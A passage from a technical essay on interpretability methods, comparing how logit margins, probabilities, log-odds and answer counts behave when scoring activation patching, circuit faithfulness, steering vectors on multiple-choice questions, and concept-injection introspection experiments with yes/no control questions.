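| Subject swapped for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is swapped, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones if measured by probability, but only slightly more important if measured by logit difference. When noise is used instead of a swap, it looks less important than the middle ones by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same pattern when they restored other numbers of layers, and they also confirmed their findings on the larger GPT-J.

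They do not fully explain the gap, but the softmax can produce one like it. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single layer at one token position adds 3 to the answer's logit. At another position, restoring each of three layers separately adds 1. The logit effects sum to 3 at both positions, so their ratio is 1. In probability, the single layer adds 15.9 percentage points, while the three layers add about 1.7 each, or 5.0 in total, so the ratio is about 3.2. Measuring in probability therefore gives more weight to positions where the effect is concentrated in a few layers.

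The two readouts also measure different things. A patch that restores only the information that the landmark is in a European capital could raise the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, which would increase the probability of "Paris" but leave its margin over "Rome" unchanged. The margin is harder to interpret under noise, because a noisy prompt has no natural wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda still compared "Paris" with "Rome" in that case, although nothing in the noisy prompt suggests Rome. Neither ratio alone can show where the model retrieves the fact.

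A clearer flaw of probability is that it can miss components that lower the right answer's logit. GPT-2 Small has two such heads, and restoring either should make "Mary" less likely. But in the corrupted run with swapped names, "Mary" already has an average probability of only 0.03, so the effect can't be lower than −0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower threshold at −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, while the margin and the KL divergence detected both.

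They then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which cut the average probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. Probability could no longer detect either head, but the margin still could. Log-probability, unlike probability, has no lower bound. A fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008, the size of the missed effect, is a drop of about 1.3 nats in log-probability.

### The case for the margin, and for log-odds

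Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it is specific. Some model components identify the next word as a name, and others determine which name. The first group raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally, so the difference between them reflects only the second group. Log-probability reflects both. It can also rise because a patch lowered the logit of another leading token, which may involve a different mechanism from raising the right answer.

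The logit difference is close to a linear function of the network's final vector, so researchers can divide it among the components that add to that vector. Probability is far from linear in that vector. In an experiment with GPT-2 Medium on the location of the Eiffel Tower, Heimersheim and Nanda show that a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produces a jump in probability. Log-probability levels off after that layer because the right answer is already ranked first. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, when the answer overtakes the last tokens ahead of it, and does not reflect the other changes.

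Their warning about patches that break the model still applies to the margin. In their comparison, log-probability, probability and discrete measures do not give this false positive. That holds for severe damage, since the right answer's probability falls almost to zero if the output becomes uniform over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. But mild flattening can raise that probability. With "Mary" at 3% and "John" at 97%, lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises "Mary" to 4.2%, so probability and log-probability give a false positive too. Only discrete measures that count top answers avoid the false positive in both cases.

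Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because of cases like their example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. Its logit increases by 9.22, but its log-probability barely changes and its probability rises by less than one percentage point. A researcher who relied on probability or log-probability could therefore dismiss a component with a very large effect on the model's internal computation.

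Another advantage of log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Wang and colleagues split the final vector of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model into 1,057 components. They took components from a run where the prompt forbade the right answer and substituted them into a run where the model was free to give it. The 35 components with the largest effects on the log-odds together suppressed the answer as strongly as all 1,057. The effects did not add up perfectly, since larger groups suppressed the answer by more than the sum of their components' separate effects.

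Log-odds compare the target with all other tokens pooled, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a rival token. This suits the forbidden-answer task, where the word that replaces the right answer varies from prompt to prompt. But log-odds are also most sensitive to changes in sharpness in the range where this argument supports using them, when the target's probability is close to 1. If one rival holds all the remaining probability, lowering β from 1 to 0.9 reduces the log-odds of a token at 99% by 0.46 nats and those of a token at 99.9999% by 1.38 nats. The second reduction divides the odds by about four without changing which answer the model prefers.

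### Large effects that rarely flip an answer

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) provides the best case against relying on flips. It reports a continuous and a discrete measure for the same patches. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and the same kind of two-name sentence, but patched much smaller parts of the network. Most patches changed an activation along a single direction to match its value in another prompt, which differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause. A successful patch would give the model the wrong name order and make it answer incorrectly with the repeated name.

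The main measure, the fractional logit-difference decrease, is 1 minus the ratio of the margin after the patch to the margin before it. It is 0% if the margin stays the same and 100% if the margin falls to zero. Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model outputs the wrong name, so it is close to a flip rate here.

| What the patch replaced | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
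|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the eighth feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One optimised direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One gradient-based direction in the running sum | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One optimised direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |

(The running sum is the vector to which each layer adds its output.)

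Makelov and colleagues prefer the continuous measure because of cases like the second row, where the patch removes nearly half the model's lead for the right name but flips only 4.2% of answers. Removing that much of the lead is a large effect, especially for a single direction. In a circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour, several components often contribute to the same signal. Three components of this strength would together reliably change the answer, but a researcher who tested each one alone and counted flips would discard all three.

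The flips are so rare because the nearest rival can't overtake the top answer unless at least one logit moves by more than half the top answer's lead. The average lead in these sentences was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, so a patch can move each name's logit by up to 1.75 in a typical sentence without causing a flip. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper on circuit discovery, uses a lemma of this kind to show that, under its assumptions, two different circuits can both reproduce all the full model's answers. A circuit that matches those answers is therefore not necessarily the only one that does.

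The number of changed answers has to be counted directly, because the average decrease in logit difference can exceed 100% even when the model gives the wrong name in fewer than half of cases. Makelov and colleagues describe a decrease above 100% as a sign that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not, but the gradient-based direction in the table reached 111.5% while the model gave the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. Large decreases on some items can pull the average past 100% while most items stay below it, and the model may sometimes output neither name. Dividing by the original logit difference also gives extra weight to items on which that difference was small.

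A sensitive measure can also correctly register a change in the output that doesn't show how the model normally does the task. Makelov and colleagues chose the 46.7% example because they consider it an illusion. Patching the whole layer didn't reduce the margin at all, and most of the single direction's effect vanished when they removed the part of it that cannot reach the output. They conclude that the patch activates a normally dormant pathway. A researcher counting flips would probably have ignored this direction, but they would have ignored a genuine component of the same strength for the same reason.

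### A change of sharpness inside the patched run

The margin removes the normaliser, log Z, but still scales with β. Normalising by the clean and corrupted runs cancels β if it is the same in all three runs, because it then appears as a factor in both the numerator and the denominator. But if the patch itself changes the sharpness, the change affects only the patched run and doesn't cancel.

If the patch does nothing except multiply the logits by β, the patched margin is β times the corrupted one, and

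effect = (1 − β) × (−m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

With margins of 3.5 and −3.5, this is (1 − β)/2. The table uses the same starting margins and adds some pushes for comparison.

| What the patch does | Margin after the patch | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers β to 0.9 | −3.15 | 0.05 |
| Lowers β to 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| Pushes the margin up by 1.75 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| Makes the output uniform | 0 | 0.50 |
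| Pushes the margin down by 0.3 | −3.80 | −0.04 |
| Pushes it down by 0.3 and lowers β to 0.9 | −3.42 | 0.01 |

A patch that destroys all information in the output appears to restore half the model's performance. In the last row, a component that works against the right answer appears to support it slightly. None of these patches makes "Mary" the preferred name, so a count of flips would be zero in every row except the uniform case, which is an exact tie. The count would not register even the genuine push of 1.75.

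Fractional logit-difference decrease has the same weakness. If a patch only rescales the logits by a factor β, the decrease is exactly 1 − β. A β of 0.533 would produce the 46.7% decrease reported by Makelov and colleagues without flipping any answer between the two names. The average alone doesn't rule this out, but it probably isn't what happened, since it would take a very large change of scale and would not explain the 4.2% of answers that did flip.

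Changes in sharpness can't explain every result, because they never change the sign of a margin between two tokens. Averages above 100% in the table of single-direction patches therefore require at least some real reversals of preference. If the clean and corrupted margins are equal and opposite, the margin crosses zero at a normalised effect of 0.5, so sharpness alone can't move the effect past that point. Restoring four heads gives an effect of 1.04, far above this limit.

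Patching in the opposite direction has the same problem. Some researchers insert corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. The margin then starts at 3.5, and flattening lowers it, as if the patch had removed something needed for the behaviour. A component that only affects sharpness could therefore appear important in both directions.

For a single head, the distortion is probably small. A 2% change of scale, as in the earlier example of self-repair through LayerNorm, would change the normalised effect by only 0.01. The risk is greater when researchers replace many activations at once, as in tests of whole circuits, where they replace every component outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

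### What circuit studies report now

The margin remains the main readout in such tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that compares methods across several tasks and models. Its first track scores proposed circuits by faithfulness:

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m_full is the full model's margin, m_circuit is the margin with only the circuit intact, and m_empty is the margin with every component replaced. The benchmark measures f for circuits of different sizes and summarizes the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues follow Zhang and Nanda in using the margin, but note that no choice is perfect.

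If m_empty is zero and a circuit reproduces all the full model's margins multiplied by β, then f equals β. A circuit that gets every answer right but has a β of 0.8 scores 0.8, and the distance measure counts the missing 0.2 as an error. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's confidence as well as its answers, but less suitable for finding out which components determine the answer.

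The performance ratio has no upper limit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark scores as high as 3.20, for Gemma-2 on the two-name task. Relative to the empty baseline, the circuits' average margin was more than three times the full model's. Heimersheim and Nanda had described how this can happen when a circuit leaves out the components that work against the right answer. A patched network with larger logits overall would also score higher, and the benchmark score does not distinguish between the two explanations.

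The second track of *MIB* mostly uses a discrete measure. This track tests whether a given part of the network represents a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. In one example, the model computes 17 + 25 while the researchers replace the activations thought to hold the carried 1 with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If those activations do hold the carried digit, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer, counting only prompts it answered correctly before the patch. For the carried digit, the best score in Llama-3.1 8B was 65%.

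A discrete measure works well here because the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer, and a change in sharpness alone can't change the top answer from 42 to 32. Heimersheim and Nanda also accept discrete measures for confirming a hypothesis, as opposed to searching for components. The two-name task is the exception in this track. Its hypothesis predicts the size of the margin, and Mueller and colleagues score the squared error of that prediction.

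Other studies vary more than the benchmark suggests:

- *The Validation Gap*, a 2025 study of arithmetic errors, adds connections to a circuit until it recovers between 99% and 101% of the full model's margin on average. A circuit with the right answers but a slightly different β would fail this test.
- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a 2026 study, still uses a difference of probabilities as its general measure.
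- *MechRL*, a 2026 study of automated circuit discovery, uses KL divergence, scaled so that a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. This penalises a change of sharpness along with every other change.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, another paper from 2026, divides the right answer's logit by the largest logit, as does *Failure by Interference*, a 2025 study of bracket matching. This cancels β, which multiplies both logits. But adding the same amount to every logit changes the ratio, even though the probabilities stay the same. Logits of 1 and 2 give a ratio of 0.5, and adding 10 to both gives 0.92. The margin is unaffected by such a shift, though it does scale with β. Another limitation is that the ratio stays at 1 whenever the right answer has the largest logit and that logit is positive, however large its lead.

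The results of circuit tests that count answers still depend on other choices in the evaluation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, using five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, instead of only those that the discovery method selected. Keeping them all raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

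Bias towards particular options can also distort answer counts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that minimising KL divergence did not ensure that a circuit reproduced the model's mistakes. For a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, adding a fitted constant to each option's logit raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 38.5% to 62.8% on questions the model got wrong, and from 59.3% to 70.3% on questions it got right. The circuit itself had not changed, so much of the original disagreement came from a general preference for some options over others.

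## Steering vectors scored on multiple-choice questions

A general bias toward some answer options can be especially harmful in steering experiments, because researchers often use lettered questions both to build a steering vector and to test it. They usually measure the margin between two answers as they vary the strength of the intervention.

### From contrasting answers to a slope

The standard steering method is contrastive activation addition, which Braun used. Rimsky and colleagues introduced it for Llama 2, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses it to make its own vectors. For a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, the researcher writes the question out twice, once ending in "(B", the short-sighted answer, and once ending in "(A", the patient one. The steering vector is the activation at the short-sighted answer's letter minus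 the activation at the patient answer's letter, taken in one middle layer and averaged over a few hundred questions.

To test the vector, the researcher gives the model new questions that end in an open bracket, adds α times the vector to the activations in the same layer, and reads the logits of the two answer letters. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the behaviour.

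Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, supplied the definitions that Braun later adopted. Their logit-difference propensity is the margin of the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, over the answer that doesn't, y⁻:

m(α) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

They computed it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the dataset averages by least squares. The slope of that line is the steerability. The seven strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, so

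steerability = Σ α·m(α) / 7

A steerability of 2 means each extra unit of α adds about 2 to the margin. Rimsky and colleagues had instead used the probability of y⁺ renormalised over the two options.

### Items that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues built vectors for 40 datasets and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They calculated the slope for each question as well as for each dataset. On many questions the slope was negative, meaning that steering towards a behaviour made the model less likely to show it. They call these questions anti-steerable, and in several datasets almost half the questions were of this kind. The slopes for the questions about immediate rewards fell into two clusters. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty seems to come more from the behaviour or its questions than from the particular model.

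One cause is the letter assigned to the wanted answer. Tan and colleagues had randomised this letter, but the slope often depended on it. In one dataset about accepting correction, the model was easier to steer when the wanted answer was B, and in one about self-awareness, it was easier when the wanted answer was A. Suppose that, per unit of α, a vector adds 0.5 to the margin of the wanted answer and also adds 1.5 to the margin of B over A. The slope is then 2 on questions where B is the wanted answer and −1 where A is. If the letters are balanced, the dataset's average slope is 0.5, even though half the items move the wrong way.

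Subtracting the model's original preference for a letter doesn't remove this bias, because it affects how far steering moves the margin, not where the margin starts. Answer letters and "Yes" or "No" wording explained much of the variation between items in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

Braun looked for other causes in 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2-7B-Chat with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. He measured effect size as the margin at α = 1 minus the margin without steering, and reliability as the share of items for which this difference is negative. He also ranked the datasets by steerability. All three measures are based on the margin rather than the number of flips.

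*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) used the same setup to test vectors built from several kinds of prompt. Every kind raised the average margin but moved the margin the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of items. On the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half.

Braun found two predictors of failure in the activations used to build the vector. The first is disagreement among the differences for individual questions, measured by the cosine of the angle between each difference and the average. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. The second is poor separation, along the steering direction, between activations for the two kinds of answer. Changing the style of the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that a single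 direction approximates some behaviours poorly. The letters might also contribute to the disagreement, since each difference is recorded at a letter and its letter component reverses when the labels are swapped. That component would dominate if the behaviour had only a weak trace in the activations.

A change in sharpness (β) can also make items move the wrong way, and here it matters whether the measure is an effect size or a slope. Steering changes an activation's length as well as its direction, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* stresses, so it may change β at the output. Suppose a vector pushes the margin up by 0.3 at α = 1 and lowers β to 0.9. An item that started at 5 ends at 0.9 × 5.3 = 4.77, so its effect size is −0.23 and it counts as moving the wrong way, although the push was in the right direction. An item that started at −5 and was pushed by −0.3 ends at −4.77 and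 counts as a success, although the push was in the wrong direction.

The slope is better protected because it uses both positive and negative steering strengths. If steering flattens the output equally at α and −α, the starting margin's contribution to the change cancels out of the slope. The flattening then makes the slope smaller but cannot reverse its sign. This protection weakens if the flattening is unequal, which can happen because a vector that lengthens an activation when added may shorten it when subtracted.

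### Probabilities that rise and then fall

As α increases, the margin can rise steadily while the log-probability rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau prove this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) for a simplified setting in which each concept is a set of tokens, each context belongs to one concept, and the trained model reproduces the data's probabilities exactly. Their steering vector is the average activation over contexts that show the target concept minus the average over contexts that don't.

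Each token then has a number M, its average log-probability in the first group of contexts minus its average log-probability in the second. Words that belong to the target concept have a positive M, and in this model no other word does. Adding α times the vector multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), after which the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. From this we can work out the slope of a token's log-probability:

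d log pᵢ / dα = Mᵢ − M̄(α)

Here M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at strength α. The formula has the same form as the one for sharpness, with M replacing the logit. Sharpening is the special case in which every token's M is proportional to its logit.

As α grows, tokens with a high M take up more of the distribution, so the average M rises. A token's probability increases while its M is above the average and decreases once the average exceeds it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of almost every token therefore has a single peak, and that tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower α than tokens within it. The probability of the tokens with the highest M rises throughout, and that of the tokens with the lowest M falls throughout.

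Suppose we steer towards joy and the next word can be one of four. The starting probabilities and values of M are invented.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" (M = 3) | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.427 | 0.831 | 0.974 |
| "happy" (M = 2) | 0.040 | 0.131 | 0.381 | 0.166 | 0.026 |
| "fine" (M = 0) | 0.250 | 0.302 | 0.118 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| "sad" (M = −1) | 0.700 | 0.513 | 0.074 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
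| Margin, "happy" over "sad" | −2.86 | −1.36 | 1.64 | 6.14 | 12.14 |

A token's log-probability at a single strength depends on the competition from every other token, and which tokens compete changes with α. The log-probability of "happy" is up 2.25 nats at α = 1.5 but down 0.42 nats at α = 5, so a researcher who measured only "happy" at α = 5 might conclude that the vector works against happiness. The word "fine" isn't a word for joy, but it gains 0.19 nats at α = 0.5 because "sad" has lost more. These effects can occur without a flattened output.

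The margin of "happy" over "sad" rises by 3 for each unit of α, so it gives the correct result at every strength in the table. The margin of "happy" over "ecstatic", however, falls by 1 per unit. How informative the margin is depends on which alternative is chosen for comparison, so it suits questions with two fixed options.

Real transformers normalise their activations, which also limits the margin. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that when the vector is added at every position of the prompt and α becomes very large, the logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt. This happens because the added vector becomes much larger than everything else in the running sum, and the final normalisation then removes its length, leaving only its direction.

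For a multiple-choice test, this means that the logit of A minus the logit of B approaches the same number on every question, so the model answers every question with the same letter. If the wanted behaviour is option A on half the questions and option B on the other half, half of these answers will show it. Counting flipped answers doesn't solve this problem. If the model originally divided its answers evenly between the letters, half of them will flip for reasons unrelated to the content of the questions.

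Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts, from "evil" to "medical". As α increased, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. They chose these tokens from the most likely ones at α = 200, so the plots are less informative about the rest of the vocabulary. They also had another model judge whether sampled texts expressed the concept. The share of texts that expressed it mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. The average loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near α = 0 and rose in both directions before levelling off.

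They advise first finding the strength at which the output starts to collapse onto a few tokens or ignore the prompt, and then searching only below it. The peak's location also differs between contexts, so a strength that is right for one question can be past the peak for another. A researcher who reports a log-probability should therefore measure it at several strengths.

### Answers that change in steps

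Discrete answers respond differently to a gradual increase in α. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. Frising and Balcells recorded the model's activations while it answered other questions in the same roles, then used linear regression to find directions in the activations that tracked the characters' scores on traits such as extraversion.

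They then added the extraversion direction to the activations at the end of a prompt, in all layers, with strengths between −0.4 and 0.4. Beyond that range, the output became gibberish. The prompt listed ten statements, five typical of extraverts ("I am the life of the party") and five typical of introverts ("I don't talk a lot"), and told the model to choose the five that suited it best.

As α increased, the most reliable vector moved the choices steadily from one type to the other, in steps that occurred at unevenly spaced strengths. A choice changes only when one statement overtakes another. Comparing two strengths would therefore suggest that steering has no effect if both were on the same step, or a large effect if they differed slightly but were on either side of an edge. Because the spacing is uneven, the number of statements changed also does not measure how far the underlying preference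 has moved.

When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the steps disappeared and the model chose in line with the description at every steering strength. Frising and Balcells conclude that explicit personality cues override the vector. The choices alone support only a weaker conclusion. The description may have blocked the vector's effect on the logits, or it may have given the extraverted statements a lead too large for the vector to reverse. Measuring the logit margins between the statements would distinguish these two explanations.

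### Letters or meanings

A steadily rising margin shows that the vector pushes one option up relative to another, but not whether it pushes the option's meaning or its letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping a steering vector fixed and reassigning the letters.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking the food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. When building their vectors, they always used the letter A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Each vector was meant to move the answer from one label to a more approving one, such as from taboo to expected. They recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had processed the scenario and the list of options, and added the vector at the same point.

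Gao and colleagues then tested the vectors with the letters assigned in all six possible ways. A vector that controls the meaning should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected", while one that controls the letter should keep favouring C. The table gives the average change in the margin between target and source, in nats, over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, minus the average effect of random vectors of the same length.

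| What A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The shift towards the original letters stayed at 3 nats or more under every assignment. The shift towards the meaning fell almost to zero in one case and reversed in two. But some of the effect depended on meaning. If the vectors had only raised the target's old letter and lowered the source's old letter by equal amounts, the right-hand column would be 0 in the three rows where two labels are swapped and about −1.5 in the last two. All the measured values are at or above these levels.

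Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and reordered the options. The vector then shifted the models toward Z or 3 instead of C, though less strongly. In Mistral-7B the shift fell from 4.7 nats with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers. In all four models the shift depended more on the label's place in the alphabetical or numerical sequence than on where the option appeared in the list.

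Most of this effect comes from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues found the few directions along which a small change in the activation most alters the logit differences between A, B and C. The part of the vector along these directions made up 15% of its squared length but had 96% of the full vector's effect on letters. Random vectors confined to the same directions changed the distribution over the options almost as much (0.091 against 0.103 on a measure related to KL divergence), but they moved the margin towards the original letter by only 0.009 in probability, against 0.207. The two interventions would therefore look nearly equal if one measured only how far the distribution moved.

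Recording the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, removed 98% of the effect on letters, but the resulting vector also had almost no effect on the intended meaning.

The result didn't hold for every model and task. In the test that also varied the label set and row order, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters, with shifts of 2.2 and 1.5 nats. It also did so on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, while the other three models followed the letters. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average over the four models favoured meaning under every reassignment. That test used different layers and strengths, so the difference can't be attributed to the subject matter alone.

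Fixed answer letters also make NormBank a harsh test. Every example that pushed the vector toward "expected" also pushed it toward "C", whereas Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters. Balancing should remove much of the problem but doesn't always remove all of it, since they still found slopes that depended on the letter.

Correcting for sharpness leaves this error in place. Suppose A now stands for normal, B for expected and C for taboo, and the logit of A is 2 above that of C. A vector built to steer from taboo to expected still raises C relative to A. A shift of 3.07, the average for this assignment, puts C ahead by 1.07. If steering also lowers β to 0.9, the observed lead is 0.96, and dividing by 0.9 restores the 1.07. The correction removes the effect of sharpness, but the remaining shift is real and still favors the taboo answer, which the vector was built to steer away from.

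If B is not ahead of both, the push also changes the model's answer from "normal" to "taboo", even though the vector was meant to make it say "expected". If the letters had kept the meanings they had when the vector was built, the same push would have flipped answers to "expected", and steering would appear to have worked by both the flip count and the margin. Detecting this mistake requires a test that changes which letter goes with which meaning while keeping the vector fixed. A vector that passes may still not affect what the model writes when it has no options to choose from.

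## Asking a model whether a concept was injected: control questions and inverted questions

Gao and colleagues kept a steering vector fixed and changed what each answer letter stood for. Introspection experiments on language models need a similar check, because many depend on "yes" or "no" answers. In these experiments, the researcher adds a concept vector to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Without the vector, the model usually answers "no". If the vector raised the probability of "yes" on every question, the model would therefore appear to detect the injection. The same would happen if the vector flattened the output distribution, because a confident "no" would move closer to even odds.

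### Lindsey's experiment with Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect an injected concept. He made a vector for each of 50 words, such as "dust" and "trumpets", by recording the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for 100 other words. In the test prompt, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He switched the vector on just before this question and left it on while the model replied.

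His readout was discrete, based on sampled written replies graded by another Claude model. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and named the right concept after claiming to detect a thought. This order excludes replies in which the vector makes the model talk about bread, for example, and the model then infers from its own words that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Without a vector, they made no false claims of detection in 100 trials.

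Lindsey tested whether the vectors merely made the model more inclined to say yes or less confident in any answer. He injected the same vectors while asking 20 control questions to which the correct answer is no. Half were factual ("Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?") and half were about the model ("Are you a human?"). The model did not answer yes more often.

This rules out a vector that makes Claude say yes to everything. It is weaker evidence against a smaller general shift toward "yes", because sampled answers reveal such a shift only on questions where "yes" already had some chance. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" start at −5 on the detection question and at −12 on a control question about breathing underwater. A general bias of 4 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7% to 27% on the detection question but only from 0.0006% to 0.03% on the control. A few hundred samples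 would show a large effect on the detection question and probably none on the control.

A model can also give more affirmative answers under injection while showing almost no sign that it recognises the concept. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. The share of affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42% under injection, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

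Requiring the model to name the concept doesn't rule out a yes-bias, since a steered model tends to mention the concept anyway. A general push towards "yes" combined with ordinary steering could produce a reply such as "Yes, the thought is about bread". Lindsey tested a related possibility, that the model claims detection because doing so lets it talk about the concept. He changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

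### The same shift on unrelated questions

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured margins in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added a concept vector only at the tokens of one sentence, such as "The door opens slowly". They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought at that sentence, and subtracted the logit of "NO" from the logit of "YES". Without an injection, this margin was −3.96, which gives "YES" about 2% of the probability shared by the two words.

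They subtracted this baseline from each margin and counted a detection whenever the result was positive. When they injected at the first layer with the highest strength, this adjusted detection accuracy reached 97.3%, where chance is 50%. The margin rose by 3.19 on average, to −0.77, so "NO" still had about 68% of the probability. The adjusted score measures whether the margin rose, not how often the model answered "YES", so a rise in the probability of "YES" from 2% to 3% would count as a detection.

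The control experiment used the same injections but asked factual questions whose correct answer is no. The margin on these questions rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general shift in the output explains all of the apparent detection, and their measurements show no effect specific to the detection question. Injections at layer 8 and later instead shifted answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "NO", by up to about 0.4.

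Three of the same researchers, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), return to the comparison in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a paper about training models to report injections. In the main text, they give a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 ± 0.033, which they again interpret as evidence of a yes-bias. In an appendix, they give the same two figures for a different experiment, with three layers, four injection strengths and a single control question, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", but conclude that the model's "Yes" answers reflect "genuine sensitivity" to the injection.

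The two readings are incompatible, and the main text's is correct. If the model detected the vector, its margin on the detection question would rise with injection strength while its margin on the control question stayed the same. A correlation of 0.999 means that the two margins shifted together. They could correlate perfectly even if one shifted a hundred times as much as the other, but the points in the main text lie on the line where the shifts are equal, so the detection question shows no shift beyond the control's.

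The appendix also describes −0.006 as the average signal on the control question, where the signal is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". That would mean the model was undecided about whether 1+1=3. In the main text, the same number is the difference between the two shifts, which is plausible and matches the earlier paper. The appendix most likely misdescribes the main text's figures.

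### Bias, flattening and loss of the answer

These comparisons show that the shift is general, but not that it is a bias towards "yes". The correct answer to every control question is "no", so a flatter output would raise their margins too. To distinguish a bias towards "yes" from a flatter output, a researcher needs inverted questions, whose correct answer is "yes".

A yes-bias adds the same amount c to every margin of "yes" over "no", whereas flattening multiplies every margin by a factor β below 1. Steering may also damage the model so badly that its answer no longer depends on the question, which leaves every margin near the same value. The table shows these three effects, along with genuine detection, for three questions with invented starting margins.

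| | Detection question | "Can humans breathe underwater?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | −4 | −8 | +8 |
| Genuine detection | −1 | −8 | +8 |
| Yes-bias of 3 | −1 | −5 | +11 |
| Flattening to β = 0.25 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Loss of the answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The margin on the detection question ends at −1 in all four cases. The margin on the underwater question rises under a yes-bias, flattening or loss of the answer, but not under genuine detection, so it separates genuine detection from the other three. Only the question about the Earth shows whether the vector favours "yes", because its margin rises under a yes-bias and falls under flattening or loss of the answer.

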